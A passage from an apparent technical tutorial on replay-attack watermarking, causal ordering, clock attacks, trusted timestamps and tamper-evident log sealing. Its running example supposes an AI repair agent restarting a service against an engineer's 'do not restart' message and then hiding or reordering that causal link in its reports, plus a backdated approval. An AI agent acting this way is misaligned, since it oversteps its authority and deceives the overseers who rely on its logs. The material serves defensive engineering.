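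During a replay, the controller receives old readings $y'_k$ and computes $-\ell y'_k$, the same commands it computed when the attacker made the recording. The detector uses only those readings and commands, so the room's true temperature doesn't affect its residual, which is $e'_k$, the disturbance from the day of the recording. That disturbance has the same distribution as today's, so $g_k$ crosses the threshold no more often than usual.

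Switching from live to recorded readings can leave a detectable mismatch. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson, explains when this mismatch reveals the replay in systems with noisy sensors, where the detector keeps a running estimate of the plant's state. The ordinary detector catches the replay unaided if the mismatch grows, but if the mismatch shrinks at every step, the alarm rate returns to the false-alarm rate.

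### Adding a secret signal to the commands

In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence for the cases where the mismatch shrinks. The controller adds a small secret random signal, now called a physical watermark, to each command and checks that the readings respond to it. In the server room the command becomes $u_k = -\ell y_k + \varphi_k$, where $\varphi_k$ is a new random number each minute, with mean zero and variance $U$. The detector receives $\varphi_k$ and includes it in the prediction, so the residual in normal operation is still $e_k$.

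The recorded readings contain the room's response to an older watermark, $\varphi'_k$:

$$y'_{k+1} = a\,y'_k + b(-\ell y'_k + \varphi'_k) + e'_k$$

The detector makes its prediction with the current watermark:

$$\hat y_{k+1} = a\,y'_k + b(-\ell y'_k + \varphi_k)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$r_{k+1} = e'_k + b(\varphi'_k - \varphi_k)$$

The three random terms are independent, so their variances add up to $q + 2b^2U$. Each term of $g_k$ now averages $1 + 2b^2U/q$ instead of 1, and over enough readings the sum rises above the threshold.

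The watermark also disturbs the room when nobody is attacking. Control engineers often measure performance by combining deviations and effort into one quantity to minimize, such as the long-run average of $y^2 + u^2$. With $a = b = q = 1$, the controller that minimizes this average has $\ell \approx 0.618$ and achieves 1.618, and the watermark adds $2.618\,U$. The table shows the trade-off between detection and performance for this example, with a threshold that gives a 1 percent false-alarm rate per test. The alarm probabilities assume that replayed readings fill the whole window.

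| Watermark variance $U$ | Added control cost | Average of $r^2/q$ under replay | Chance of an alarm, $T = 50$ | Chance of an alarm, $T = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 1.2 | 10% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 1.5 | 44% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 2.0 | 89% | over 99% |

A longer window improves detection without further degrading control, but collecting 200 readings takes more than three hours, and the servers may have overheated by then. Detection in this example requires a long window or a watermark strong enough to degrade control substantially, because the room's disturbances are large compared with the effect of a command. Detection depends on $b^2U/q$, so a precise machine with a small $q$ needs a much weaker watermark.

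Designers have also improved detection for the same loss of control performance. For a plant with several inputs, Liu and colleagues report that the best watermark of this kind moves all the inputs in one fixed combination. They also describe periodic schemes, which run the watermark only part of the time, and a method that learns the plant's parameters while the plant operates. This method assumes that no attack occurs during the learning phase.

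### Attackers who estimate the watermark

The derivation depends on the attacker not knowing $\varphi_k$. An attacker who knows both $\varphi_k$ and how the plant responds can replace the old watermark's effect in the recording with that of the current one. The residual is then $e'_k$ again, and the test fails to detect the replay.

In *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016) built an attacker that listens to the commands as well as the readings. It uses an adaptive filter, a program that keeps correcting its estimate of how one signal depends on another, to separate the watermark from the rest of the command and learn how the plant responds. They ran 500 simulations of a simplified chemical plant and measured the share of each attack during which the alarm was on. The median share was above 0.9 for plain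 replay but only about 0.2 for the attacker with the filter.

They switched between several watermarks with different distributions to give the attacker's filter less time to learn each one. Switching every 7 time steps detected the attacker better than switching every 20, and both did better than a single fixed watermark. An attacker with a faster filter would presumably force the defender to switch even faster.

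The multiplicative watermark of Riccardo Ferrari and André Teixeira, which Liu and colleagues describe, instead puts the secret at the sensor. A filter scrambles each sensor's output using secret parameters, and a matching filter at the controller restores it. As long as the two filters stay synchronised, the watermark doesn't reduce control performance in normal operation. The parameters change from time to time, so a recording made under old parameters comes out distorted when replayed. If the parameters haven't changed since the recording, the replay goes undetected. The sensor also needs enough computing power to run the filter.

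### Replay against learned controllers

These designs mostly assume a linear plant with known equations. Recent work replaces either the equations or the choice of watermark with something learned.

*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to set the strength of the watermark on machine tools. The learned policy uses the latest measurement and the detector's estimated probability of an attack to set the watermark's variance $U$ for the next step. Its reward falls as the watermark and the disturbance to the machine's motion grow, and rises as the estimated probability approaches 0 or 1.

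They used a digital emulator of a Siemens controller to train variants with parts of this reward removed. The full policy took about one time step to detect a replay, while a policy rewarded only for saving energy took 34 on average. A policy rewarded only for the detector's certainty raised the alarm immediately, but disturbed the motion about a hundred times as much as the full policy. A simple rule that strengthened the watermark as suspicion grew was less reliable, because the watermark stayed too weak to create suspicion. In a test on a physical stepper motor, the attacker replayed measurements and reversed the commands, and the estimated probability of attack reached 1 within five samples. A single motor is much simpler than a factory, but few results in this area come from real hardware.

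Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, extended the method to a robot arm steered by a neural network from camera images. In simulation, the arm had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. No simple equation describes how the next image depends on a command, so they trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers and another to predict how those numbers would change under the watermarked commands. The detector compares the prediction with the compressed version of the images that arrive.

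| Test, 30 runs in each condition | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark: replays detected, with no alarm before the attack began | 0 | 29 |
| Watermark: false alarms in runs without an attack | 0 | 6 |
| Safety stop: runs in which the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm | 20 | 0 |

The median delay before detection was 1.23 seconds, so at 30 commands a second the robot acted on old images for about 37 commands. The safety test kept the watermark on throughout and compared a robot that kept going with one that braked to a halt once the detector flagged an attack with high confidence. Two of the braking robot's 30 stops came before the attack started. A false alarm in one out of five clean runs is too many for a production line, and Parameshwaran and colleagues acknowledge that unnecessary stops remain a limitation. The stop also relies on trusted measurements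 of the arm's position and speed, which the simulated attacker could not alter.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning may have no model of its plant from which to predict readings. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use what it has learned instead, and consider an attacker who learns the plant and generates false readings rather than replaying old ones. Such a controller has an estimate $\hat Q(x,u)$ of the total future reward from taking action $u$ in state $x$. After each step the detector computes

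$$d = \hat Q(x,u) - r - \gamma \hat V(x')$$

where $r$ is now the reward received, $x'$ is the next state that the sensors report, $\hat V(x')$ is the estimated value of the best action there, and $\gamma$ is a discount on future rewards. If the readings are honest and the estimates are good, $d$ averages close to zero. The detector averages $d$ separately for each pair of state and action, and raises an alarm if any average is larger in size than $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the error in $\hat Q$.

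Rani and Franceschetti prove that, given enough observations, this test guarantees detection without false alarms only if

$$\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$$

Here $\Phi$ is the smallest error in expected reward, over all pairs of state and action, caused by the attacker's imperfect model. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the guarantee requires $\Phi$ to exceed 1.9, so it no longer holds if the attacker has copied even one pair accurately. The controller's learning time therefore has to grow in proportion to the attacker's, which is difficult when the attacker may have been listening for months.

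### Authenticating the sensor

A simpler defence is for the sensor to sign each reading together with a counter, so that the controller can reject old readings. This blocks a replay over the network at the first message and doesn't disturb the plant. But a signature protects a reading only between the sensor's electronics and the program that checks the signature.

| Where the attacker replaces the readings | Signed readings with a counter | Watermark in the commands |
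|---|---|---|
| On the network | Rejected at once | Detectable after a delay |
| Inside the sensor, with access to its key | Accepted | Detectable if the attacker cannot estimate the watermark |
| In front of the sensor, such as a screen before a camera | Accepted | Detectable if the attacker cannot estimate the watermark |
| Inside the controller, after the signature check | Accepted | Detectable only if the watermark and the alarm are out of the attacker's reach |

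Stuxnet belongs in the last row. Its code handled the sensor values inside the controller, so it could have let genuine signed readings pass the check and then replaced them. Signing would also have missed the suspected change to the pressure sensors' calibration, because a wrongly calibrated sensor signs wrong values. A watermark could have exposed the loop, since 21 seconds of old readings would not have changed in response to new commands. But malware with that much control could have read the watermark or suppressed the alarm. The detector therefore needs to run on a separate machine with its own connection to the sensors, and the controller should receive only the watermark for the current step.

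## Establishing the order and time of events

A log can put events in the wrong order even when every message is genuine and new. In the shop's log, the engineer approves at 02:16:10 and the harness restarts the checkout at 02:16:12. A reader can infer three things from those entries: the approval came before the restart, it could have led to the restart, and it happened at 02:16:10. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false. If the harness's clock is ten minutes slow, the times are wrong but the order is right. If the approval was still crossing the network when the harness restarted the service, it came first but could not have led to the restart.

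Leslie Lamport separated order from clock time in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). When people say something happened at 3:15, he wrote, they mean it happened after their clock read 3:15 and before it read 3:16. A timestamp therefore compares an event with one clock, and two machines whose clocks disagree can timestamp events in the wrong order. Lamport defined order by messages instead. In a later note on the paper, he traced the idea to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events happened first unless one could have affected the other.

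### Happened-before and vector clocks

Lamport's relation, happened-before, has the symbol $\to$ and three rules:

1. If one program performs $A$ and later $B$, then $A \to B$.
2. If $A$ is the sending of a message and $B$ is its receipt, then $A \to B$.
3. If $A \to B$ and $B \to C$, then $A \to C$.

If neither $A \to B$ nor $B \to A$, the events are concurrent, even if they happened minutes apart. This means neither could have affected the other through these messages.

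Lamport also gave each program a counter to number its events. The program adds one to the counter for every event and attaches the counter's value to every message it sends. A program that receives a message raises its own counter above the attached value. If $A \to B$, then $A$ has the lower number. But $A$ can also have the lower number when the two events are concurrent, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether $A$ could have affected $B$.

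Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed in the late 1980s, remove this ambiguity. Each participant keeps a list of counters, one for every participant, and adds one to its own counter at each event. It attaches the list to every message, and the recipient updates its own list by keeping the larger of the two numbers in each position. $A \to B$ exactly when no number in $A$'s list is larger than the matching number in $B$'s list and the two lists differ.

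Suppose the shop splits its agent into a diagnosis agent, which reads the telemetry and can clear caches, and a repair agent, which can restart services after asking the engineer. Each list below gives the counters of the diagnosis agent, the repair agent and the engineer's phone, in that order.

| Event | Vector |
|---|---|
| The diagnosis agent reports high memory use to the repair agent | [1, 0, 0] |
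| The repair agent receives the report | [1, 1, 0] |
| The repair agent asks for approval | [1, 2, 0] |
| The phone receives the request | [1, 2, 1] |
| The diagnosis agent clears the checkout's cache | [2, 0, 0] |
| The engineer approves | [1, 2, 2] |
| The repair agent receives the approval | [1, 3, 2] |
| The repair agent restarts the checkout | [1, 4, 2] |

The approval, [1, 2, 2], happened before the restart, [1, 4, 2], because no number in its list is larger than the number in the same position in the restart's list. The cache clearing, [2, 0, 0], and the restart are concurrent, because each list has a larger number than the other in at least one position. When memory use falls a minute later, either action could be the reason. Someone reading a plain list sorted by time would see the restart last and probably credit it with the recovery.

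Vector clocks miss any influence that travels outside the messages that carry them. Both agents act on the checkout server, so clearing the cache could have changed what the restart did. The vectors can capture this only if the server has its own counter in the list. They don't record a phone call between two engineers. Even a perfect vector clock shows only that one event could have affected another, not that it did.

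### Forged and denied causes

The rules also assume that every participant follows them. Smith and Tygar (1994), in *Security and Privacy for Partial Order Time*, give the example of a broker who receives a large order from a client and first buys shares for himself, expecting the order to raise the price. He attaches to his purchase the vector he held before the client's message arrived, so according to the vectors, his purchase did not follow the client's order. Reiter and Gong would call this causal denial. If the engineer wrote "do not restart, sale in progress", the repair agent could likewise restart the checkout and attach a vector from before her message arrived.

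A participant forges a link by raising a counter that belongs to someone else. The repair agent could set the engineer's counter to 2 before she had approved anything, and its restart would seem to follow an approval that did not exist. Smith and Tygar's *Signed Vector Timestamps* (1993) prevents this by having each participant sign its own counter. The repair agent cannot get the engineer's signature on the number 2 until she has produced it. It can still save her older signed counters and use them later, so signing does not prevent denial.

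Smith and Tygar also describe three earlier protocols that match Reiter and Gong's aims. In piggybacking, each message carries a signed record of all the messages sent before it. This makes links harder to forge, but a dishonest participant can still hide them. In the conservative protocol, a sender waits until the recipients have acknowledged its previous messages before sending another. The causality server is a trusted intermediary that receives all messages and passes them on in a single order. Smith and Tygar object that waiting and central ordering change the order in which messages arrive and cannot reliably establish that two events were unrelated. These drawbacks matter little for a shop with a few commands an hour. LogAct's shared log, through which its programs exchange every intention, vote and decision, works much like a causality server.

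Smith and Tygar's solution puts a tamper-resistant chip in each machine. The chip keeps the vector, encrypts it so that the host can't read or change it, and handles every incoming and outgoing message. A dishonest broker could still have the chip seal a purchase order, then hold the order back and send it only if a client's large order arrived. To counter this, the chip can require an acknowledgement from the recipient's chip and resend the order until it receives one. Dishonest participants can still hide some links if they can communicate without their chips.

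*Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2025) proves a limit on any algorithm that collects a history from every participant and works out which events happened before which. In an asynchronous network, where there is no limit on how slow messages and programs can be, a single dishonest participant can make the collected history wrong, even if the algorithm uses cryptography.

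In the shop, for example, the repair agent receives "do not restart", sends the restart command, and reports the two events in the opposite order. Both messages are genuine and their signatures verify, but only the repair agent knows which event came first on its own machine. Misra and Kshemkalyani show that knowing which participants are dishonest would not help, because a dishonest agent may still have reported this particular pair correctly. Hashing each event together with the earlier ones does not help either, because the agent can compute valid hashes over the false order.

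In *Detecting causality in the presence of Byzantine processes* (2024), Misra and Kshemkalyani show that the problem can be solved if message and program delays have known limits. The table combines the two papers' results for messages sent and received.

| Assumptions | Can a false link enter the history? | Can a real link go missing? |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on delays, private messages, no cryptography | Yes | Yes |
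| No limit on delays, reliable broadcast to everyone, fewer than a third dishonest | No | Yes |
| No limit on delays, private messages with cryptography, fewer than a third dishonest | No, if the content of the messages doesn't matter | Yes |
| Known limits, $3t+1$ copies of each participant, at most $t$ of them dishonest | No | No |
| Known limits, threshold encryption, no hidden communication | No | No |
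| Known limits, threshold encryption, hidden communication | No | Yes |

(Threshold encryption requires several participants to cooperate before anyone can decrypt a message.)

The solutions are hard to apply to agents. With $t = 1$, the shop's two agents and its engineer would each need four copies, which is impossible for the engineer, and each message between two participants would become 16. The honest copies must also give identical outputs, which language models often don't. The method with less overhead assumes that participants have no hidden way to communicate, which is hard to guarantee for agents that share files and can browse the web. An attacker who can delay messages may also break the limit both methods depend on.

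Misra and Kshemkalyani also prove that cryptography can always reveal a link between two events if some chain of messages connects them through honest participants only. They doubt that this result is useful in practice, because nobody can tell from the history whether such a chain exists. A designer can still make such a chain more likely, for example by having the engineer's phone send the approval straight to the checkout server. Then only the phone and the server have to be honest, and the repair agent can no longer break the chain.

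Trusted hardware is another way around the impossibility, and Misra and Kshemkalyani cite *Building a Verifiable Logical Clock for P2P Networks* (2024) when discussing it. They object that a component everyone knows to be honest amounts to a central authority, and that assuming one exists makes many famously unsolvable problems easy. Their objection is fair in theory, but an organization that can afford such a component has no reason to avoid using it.

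Forged links do more damage in systems that hold a message back until everything that caused it has arrived, because a recipient could wait forever for a message that nobody sent. *Byzantine-Tolerant Causal Ordering for Unicasts, Multicasts, and Broadcasts* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2024) shows that when delays have no limit, cryptography can guarantee both delivery and correct order only for chains of honest participants. If delays have a known limit, private messages can have the same guarantee without cryptography. The simpler of the paper's two methods makes each sender wait until its last message has arrived before sending another, much like the conservative protocol.

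### Attacks on clocks

Vectors don't tell an investigator what time something happened, so logs also rely on physical clocks. Most computers set theirs with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The computer notes the time $t_1$ when it sends a request to a time server. The server notes the request's arrival at $t_2$ and its own reply at $t_3$, and the computer notes the reply's arrival at $t_4$. The computer then estimates how far the server's clock is ahead of its own:

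$$\theta = \frac{(t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_4)}{2}$$

The formula assumes that the request and the reply take the same time to arrive. An attacker who holds the reply back for one second makes $t_4$ a second larger, so $\theta$ comes out half a second too low and the computer sets its clock half a second slow. That is enough to reverse the recorded order of two events that happened close together on different machines.

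Plain NTP replies are usually unauthenticated, so an attacker on the network path can also write a false time into them. The reference NTP program refuses by default to correct a running clock by more than 1,000 seconds, but a four-minute change is only 240 seconds. If an attacker sets the harness's clock back four minutes after the restart, an approval that arrives at 02:20:10 is timestamped 02:16:10. Any log viewer that sorts by time will then show the approval before the restart.

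Network Time Security, a 2020 standard, authenticates the time server's replies. The computer first opens a TLS connection to the server and obtains keys. Each reply then carries an authentication code and repeats the request's nonce, so the computer can detect forged and replayed replies. An attacker can still delay a reply, but the resulting error can't exceed half the round trip, and the computer can discard slow replies. A machine that starts up with a badly wrong clock can't reliably check whether the server's TLS certificate has expired, because the check depends on the date.

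A time server can also be wrong or dishonest, and Roughtime, which Google introduced in 2016, lets a client prove it. The client sends a random value, and the server signs it together with the time and a margin of error. The client then uses a hash of that reply to make its request to a second server, so the second reply must be later than the first. If the first server signed 02:20 and the second signs 02:12, at least one of them is wrong, and anyone can confirm this from the signed replies. The client goes through its list of servers twice, because a server whose clock is behind contradicts only the servers that replied before it.

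These protocols protect a machine whose owner wants the right time, but they don't stop an operator from setting the clock wrong by hand or writing a false time, such as 02:16:10, in a log entry.

### Trusted timestamps and bracketing

A timestamp constrains the operator only if someone else issues it. Under RFC 3161, a 2001 standard, the operator sends the hash of an entry to a timestamping authority, which never sees the entry itself. The authority adds the time, signs both and returns them as a token. The token proves that the entry existed by that time if the authority is honest and nobody has stolen its key. Bindschaedler and colleagues think that such an authority may be cheaper and simpler than their blockchain when both sides have agreed on an auditor in advance.

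In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published a scheme that makes it hard for the timestamping authority itself to backdate a certificate. Each certificate contains the customer's hash and the time, the previous customer's name, time and hash, and a hash of the previous certificate's link. The authority also tells each customer who came next. To backdate a certificate, the authority would have to fit it between two that other customers already held, and anyone in doubt could ask those customers for theirs. The authority could still invent a long series of fictitious customers. To prevent this, Surety, the company Haber and Stornetta founded, began in 1995 to publish a weekly hash in *The New York Times*, because nobody can recall and reprint every copy of a newspaper.

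A token gives the latest time at which an entry could have been made, but the shop could obtain one today for an entry that is a year old. To show that an entry is not older than it seems, its writer includes a public value that nobody could have known earlier, such as the latest block hash from Bitcoin or the random number that NIST's beacon publishes every minute. If the value appeared at $t_R$ and the authority's token has the time $t_S$, then the entry was made at a time $t$ such that

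$$t_R < t \le t_S$$

An investigator can use timestamps to prove that entry $A$ came before entry $B$ only if $A$'s latest possible time is no later than $B$'s earliest. If the two ranges of possible times overlap, the timestamps don't establish the order.

Someone backdating an approval can copy an old public value from an archive, but they can't obtain a token with an old time. The public value prevents someone from passing off an old approval as new, because the old approval can't contain today's value even if they obtain a token for it today.

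These limits apply to the log entry, but not necessarily to the event it describes. An engineer's approval is her signature, so dating the signed message dates the approval. But a restart happens on a server, and the harness could write the entry about it an hour late, or in advance, and the limits would still be correct for the entry.

Hashes can also prove order without a clock. If entry $B$ contains the hash of entry $A$, and $A$ includes a random number so that nobody could guess its hash in advance, then $B$ must be later than $A$.

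### Parallel tool calls and delegated tasks

An agent can call several tools at once, but its log is usually a single list. Suppose the repair agent makes three calls at 02:15:00, and the harness records each result when it arrives.

| Position in the log | Tool call | When the tool did its work | When the result arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the release history | 02:15:01 | 02:15:02 |
| 2 | Clear the checkout's cache | 02:15:04 | 02:15:05 |
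| 3 | Read memory use: 94 percent | 02:15:01 | 02:15:08 |

The tool measured memory use at 94 percent three seconds before the agent cleared the cache, but it was slow to return the reading, so the list shows the reading after the clearing. An agent that assumes the list shows the order of events will conclude that clearing the cache failed, and will propose a restart that the shop may not need.

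The list gives the order of observation, which is the order in which results reached the harness. The order of occurrence is the order in which events happened on the servers. An investigator needs the order of occurrence to explain why memory fell, but needs the order of observation to explain why the agent proposed a restart, because the model could act only on results it had already received.

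Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder also writes parallel results one at a time and numbers them with a simple counter, not a vector clock. It can optionally mark the results as one concurrent group, so that readers know not to infer causes from their order. In their tests, the recorder detected every attempt to reorder existing entries but, like any seal, it can't detect when new entries are written in a false order.

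A harness can preserve more of the true order by recording when each call started and finished, and when the tool took its measurement. If one call finished before another started, their order is clear. If the calls overlapped, a reader should treat the order as unknown unless the tools supplied their own times. For each action the model proposes, the harness should also list the results that were in the model's context (its input text). Bindschaedler and colleagues include a field for the sources and earlier tool outputs behind an action. Such a list shows only possible causes, since a model may ignore most of its input.

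When one agent delegates a task to another, the two may keep separate logs with different clocks. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' format, the second agent records who made the request, how much authority came with it, and the hash of the first agent's log entry for it. If that hash was unpredictable, the second agent must have written its record after the request. When the task is done, the first agent can record the hash of the second agent's last entry. This places all the delegated work between two entries in the first agent's log, regardless of what the two clocks read.

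The second agent can still leave out the parent hash and claim the work was its own idea, which is causal denial. When the agents belong to different organisations, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signed token that states what the first agent authorised. The token proves that the first agent delegated the task, but the second agent must still present it.

### Tracing causes in a graph held by a cloud provider

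Investigators often trace an attack through a provenance graph. Its nodes are programs, files and network connections, and its arrows show how one affected another, for instance when a program wrote to a file. A simple provenance graph loses the order of events. If a program sends a message and later reads a secret file, the arrows still run from the file through the program to the message, which wrongly suggests that the message could have leaked the secret. A versioned graph avoids this error by creating a new node each time something changes, so the message connects to the version of the program from before it read the file.

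Many companies store these logs with a cloud provider and let it search the graph. *VCAUSE* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where the provider, or an intruder there, drops or alters part of the record. If the shop's provider left out the cache clearing, the restart would be the only explanation for the fall in memory use. The shop could download every log and repeat the search, but that would defeat the purpose of having the provider search.

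In VCAUSE, each monitored machine keeps the versions of each program and file in a separate Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that allows a short proof that an item belongs to it. The versions are in time order, so the provider can prove that it has returned the last one before the moment in question. Another tree combines all of these trees, and the machine signs the top hash of that combined tree. Every node also has two digests, one for the paths leading into it and one for the paths leading out. If the provider omits the cache clearing from the paths leading to the fall in memory, the digest for those paths no longer matches.

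Song and colleagues' prototype processed 25 million log entries in two minutes and produced a proof for a search result of 100,000 nodes in 49 milliseconds. It added less than 1 percent to the work of the monitored machines and 3.36 percent to the provider's. Checking a provider's answer therefore takes little computing work. However, VCAUSE relies on other methods to keep the records on the monitored machines accurate, so a valid proof can still cover a false event or a false time. Like Lamport's relation, the arrows show only what could have affected the checkout, not what did.

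### A backdated approval

Suppose the harness restarted the checkout at 02:16:12 without permission. The engineer approved the restart at 02:20:10, thinking it had not happened yet, and the operator then changed the approval's time to 02:16:10. The altered log looks exactly like the original example. The engineer's phone had included a public value in the approval and obtained a token for it, and the checkout server had obtained a token for its own restart entry.

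| Evidence | What it indicates | Who could have falsified it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's log | Approval at 02:16:10, restart at 02:16:12 | The operator |
| The time inside the signed approval | The phone's clock read 02:20:10 | The engineer, or someone who shifted the phone's clock |
| A public value from 02:20:00 in the approval | She signed after 02:20:00 | Someone who knew the value before its publication |
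| A token for the approval | The approval existed by 02:20:12 | The timestamping authority |
| A token for the server's restart entry | The entry existed by 02:16:14 | The timestamping authority |

The public value and the server's token expose the change. The token shows that the server had recorded the restart by 02:16:14, and the public value shows that the engineer could not have signed the approval before 02:20:00. An operator might reply that the server wrote its entry before the restart, so the investigator should also check when the service's process started and when customers lost their baskets. The approval's own token doesn't help here, because it shows only that the engineer signed by 02:20:12.

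The case is harder if the engineer helps with the deception. At 02:20:10 she sets her phone's clock back and signs an approval containing a public value from 02:16:00. The evidence now shows only that she signed it between 02:16:00 and 02:20:12. The restart falls inside that range, so the evidence no longer proves whether the approval came before or after it.

The shop can settle such cases in advance by requiring proof that the approval came first. The checkout server, which should verify the signed approval anyway, copies the approval's hash into its restart entry before requesting a token. An entry that existed by 02:16:14 cannot contain the hash of an approval that the engineer signed at 02:20:10, whatever time her phone showed. If the hash is missing, the shop treats the restart as unauthorised.

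## Sealing entries so that later changes show

A token from a timestamping authority protects only the entry it covers. If someone edits another entry, or deletes another entry along with its token, the first token stays valid. To detect changes anywhere in a log, designers add a seal, which is a set of values computed from the entries. A verifier can recompute these values later.

The simplest seal is a hash of each entry stored beside it, but an attacker can replace both together. Each hash also covers only its own entry, so deleting an entry with its hash, or swapping two entries along with their hashes, causes no mismatch. Keeping the hashes on another machine would prevent both problems, but that machine would have to receive and store a value for every entry.

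### Hash chains

With a hash chain, the verifier needs to keep only one value safe. Let $m_i$ be the text of entry $i$, $H$ the hash function and $\|$ the joining of two texts. The chain starts from a fixed value $h_0$, and each entry adds

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i)$$

Suppose the agent proposes a restart ($m_1$), the engineer refuses it ($m_2$), and the harness restarts the service anyway ($m_3$). The log then contains

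$$h_1 = H(h_0 \,\|\, m_1), \qquad h_2 = H(h_1 \,\|\, m_2), \qquad h_3 = H(h_2 \,\|\, m_3)$$

Later somebody changes "refuses" to "approves", which turns $m_2$ into $m_2'$.

| What the attacker replaces | What the verifier computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $m_2$ | $H(h_1 \,\|\, m_2') = h_2'$, but the log has $h_2$ | Mismatch at entry 2 |
| $m_2$ and $h_2$ | $H(h_2' \,\|\, m_3) = h_3'$, but the log has $h_3$ | Mismatch at entry 3 |
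| $m_2$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ | Every value matches | No mismatch, but the chain now ends in $h_3'$ |

A verifier who wrote down $h_3$ beforehand also detects the third attack, because the attacker can't find an altered log that ends in the same hash. The attack goes undetected if the verifier has only the log. The extra computing won't stop an attacker, since a laptop can recompute ten million links in under a minute.

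There must also be only one way to split the joined text back into fields. The fields "pay 1" and "0 euros" join to the same text as "pay 10" and " euros", so an attacker could move the boundary between fields without changing the hash. Designs prevent this by including the length of each field or by using a standard format.

### Adding a key

If the harness computes a MAC instead of a hash, an attacker needs the key $K$ to repair the chain after an edit:

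$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_K(i \,\|\, m_i \,\|\, t_{i-1})$$

This stops someone who can write to the log file but has no access to the program that seals it. It doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the harness, because the harness keeps $K$ in memory to seal each new entry. The verifier also needs $K$, and so could forge the log.

If the harness instead signs the chain's hash with its private key, $s_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(h_i)$, the verifier needs only the public key. One signature on the newest hash covers every earlier entry, so the harness doesn't have to sign each one. But the harness still holds the private key, and *SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021) warns that an intruder with full control of a machine can alter even a signed log.

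### Replacing and erasing the key

In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed that the machine keep replacing its key and erase each old one. It computes each new key from the last with a one-way function, so an intruder who finds the current key can work out later keys but not earlier ones. Cryptographers call this forward security. John Kelsey wrote in an email, quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that at least two other people had the same idea independently.

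In the method of Schneier and Kelsey, the key changes after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine both start with a secret $A_0$. To write entry $j$, with data $D_j$ and type $W_j$, the logging machine does the following:

1. It computes an encryption key, $K_j = H(\text{"Encryption Key"}, W_j, A_j)$, and encrypts the data to get $E_{K_j}(D_j)$.
2. It extends the hash chain: $Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, E_{K_j}(D_j), W_j)$.
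3. It seals the chain: $Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j)$.
4. It stores $W_j$, the encrypted data, $Y_j$ and $Z_j$ in the log.
5. It computes the next key, $A_{j+1} = H(\text{"Increment Hash"}, A_j)$, and erases $A_j$ and $K_j$.

The trusted machine can derive every key from $A_0$, so it can check and read the whole log. It can also give an auditor $K_j$ for a single entry. The auditor can then read that entry but can't forge it, because nobody can compute $A_j$ from $K_j$.

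If an intruder takes over the shop's harness at 02:15, after entry 2, the harness holds only $A_3$. Changing the alert in entry 1 would require $A_1$, which the intruder could get from $A_3$ only by running the hash function backwards. However, an intruder who arrives before step 5 of an entry also gets that entry's key and can rewrite the entry.

The scheme also depends on erasing every copy of each old key. Copies can survive in a backup, in memory the operating system has copied to disk, or in a virtual machine snapshot.

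### Cutting entries off the end

If an attacker deletes $m_3$ and $h_3$ from the three-entry chain, $h_1$ and $h_2$ still match their entries. The same holds for a chain of MACs or signatures, because no entry depends on later ones. An intruder can therefore delete any number of the newest entries, which are the most likely to describe the break-in, and leave a valid chain.

To detect truncation, the verifier needs a record stored outside the log, such as the note "3 entries, latest hash $h_3$". It then checks that the log still has at least three entries and that the third hash is $h_3$. An attacker can still remove entries added after the latest note undetected, so if the shop stores a new note every ten minutes, up to the last ten minutes of entries can be lost.

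Forward-secure keys make truncation harder to hide. Suppose the intruder arrives after entry 5 and cuts entries 3 to 5. The next entry would need a MAC made with $A_3$, which the harness has erased, so the log has to stop at entry 2. Schneier and Kelsey make an early stop look suspicious by having the machine write a closing entry at every orderly shutdown and then erase its last key. The intruder can't move that closing entry earlier. A crash also leaves a log without a closing entry, so its absence doesn't prove an attack.

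An intruder might instead delete the whole log and pretend that it never started. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the logging machine therefore registers each new log with the trusted machine and waits for a reply. If no valid reply arrives by a deadline, the logging machine writes an entry giving the reason and closes the log. The trusted machine should receive at least that entry from every log it has registered.

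### Rewriting the whole chain

A verifier who has only the log and the key can't tell the original chain from one that somebody has recomputed from the first entry. How hard it is to recompute the chain depends on who has the key.

| Seal | What an attacker needs to rewrite everything | Who has it in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Permission to write to the log | The operator, and an intruder on the harness |
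| MACs with one key | The key | The operator, the verifier, and an intruder on the harness |
| Signatures with one key | The private key | The operator, and an intruder on the harness |
| MACs with keys that change | The first key, $A_0$ | The verifier, and the operator if it runs the verifier |
| Signatures with keys that change | The first private key | Nobody, unless the operator kept a copy |

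Forward security protects the log against intruders who arrive later, but not against whoever set up the keys. If the shop's operator also runs the trusted machine, it can derive all the keys from $A_0$, change the engineer's refusal to an approval and reseal the night's entries from the start. With signatures whose keys change, the verifier can no longer forge entries, and Kelsey's email credits Jason Holt with extending the method to such signatures. But an outsider can't check that the operator erased the first private key. The remaining protection is to keep a copy of the latest hash with somebody the operator can't control.

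### Flaws in the systemd journal

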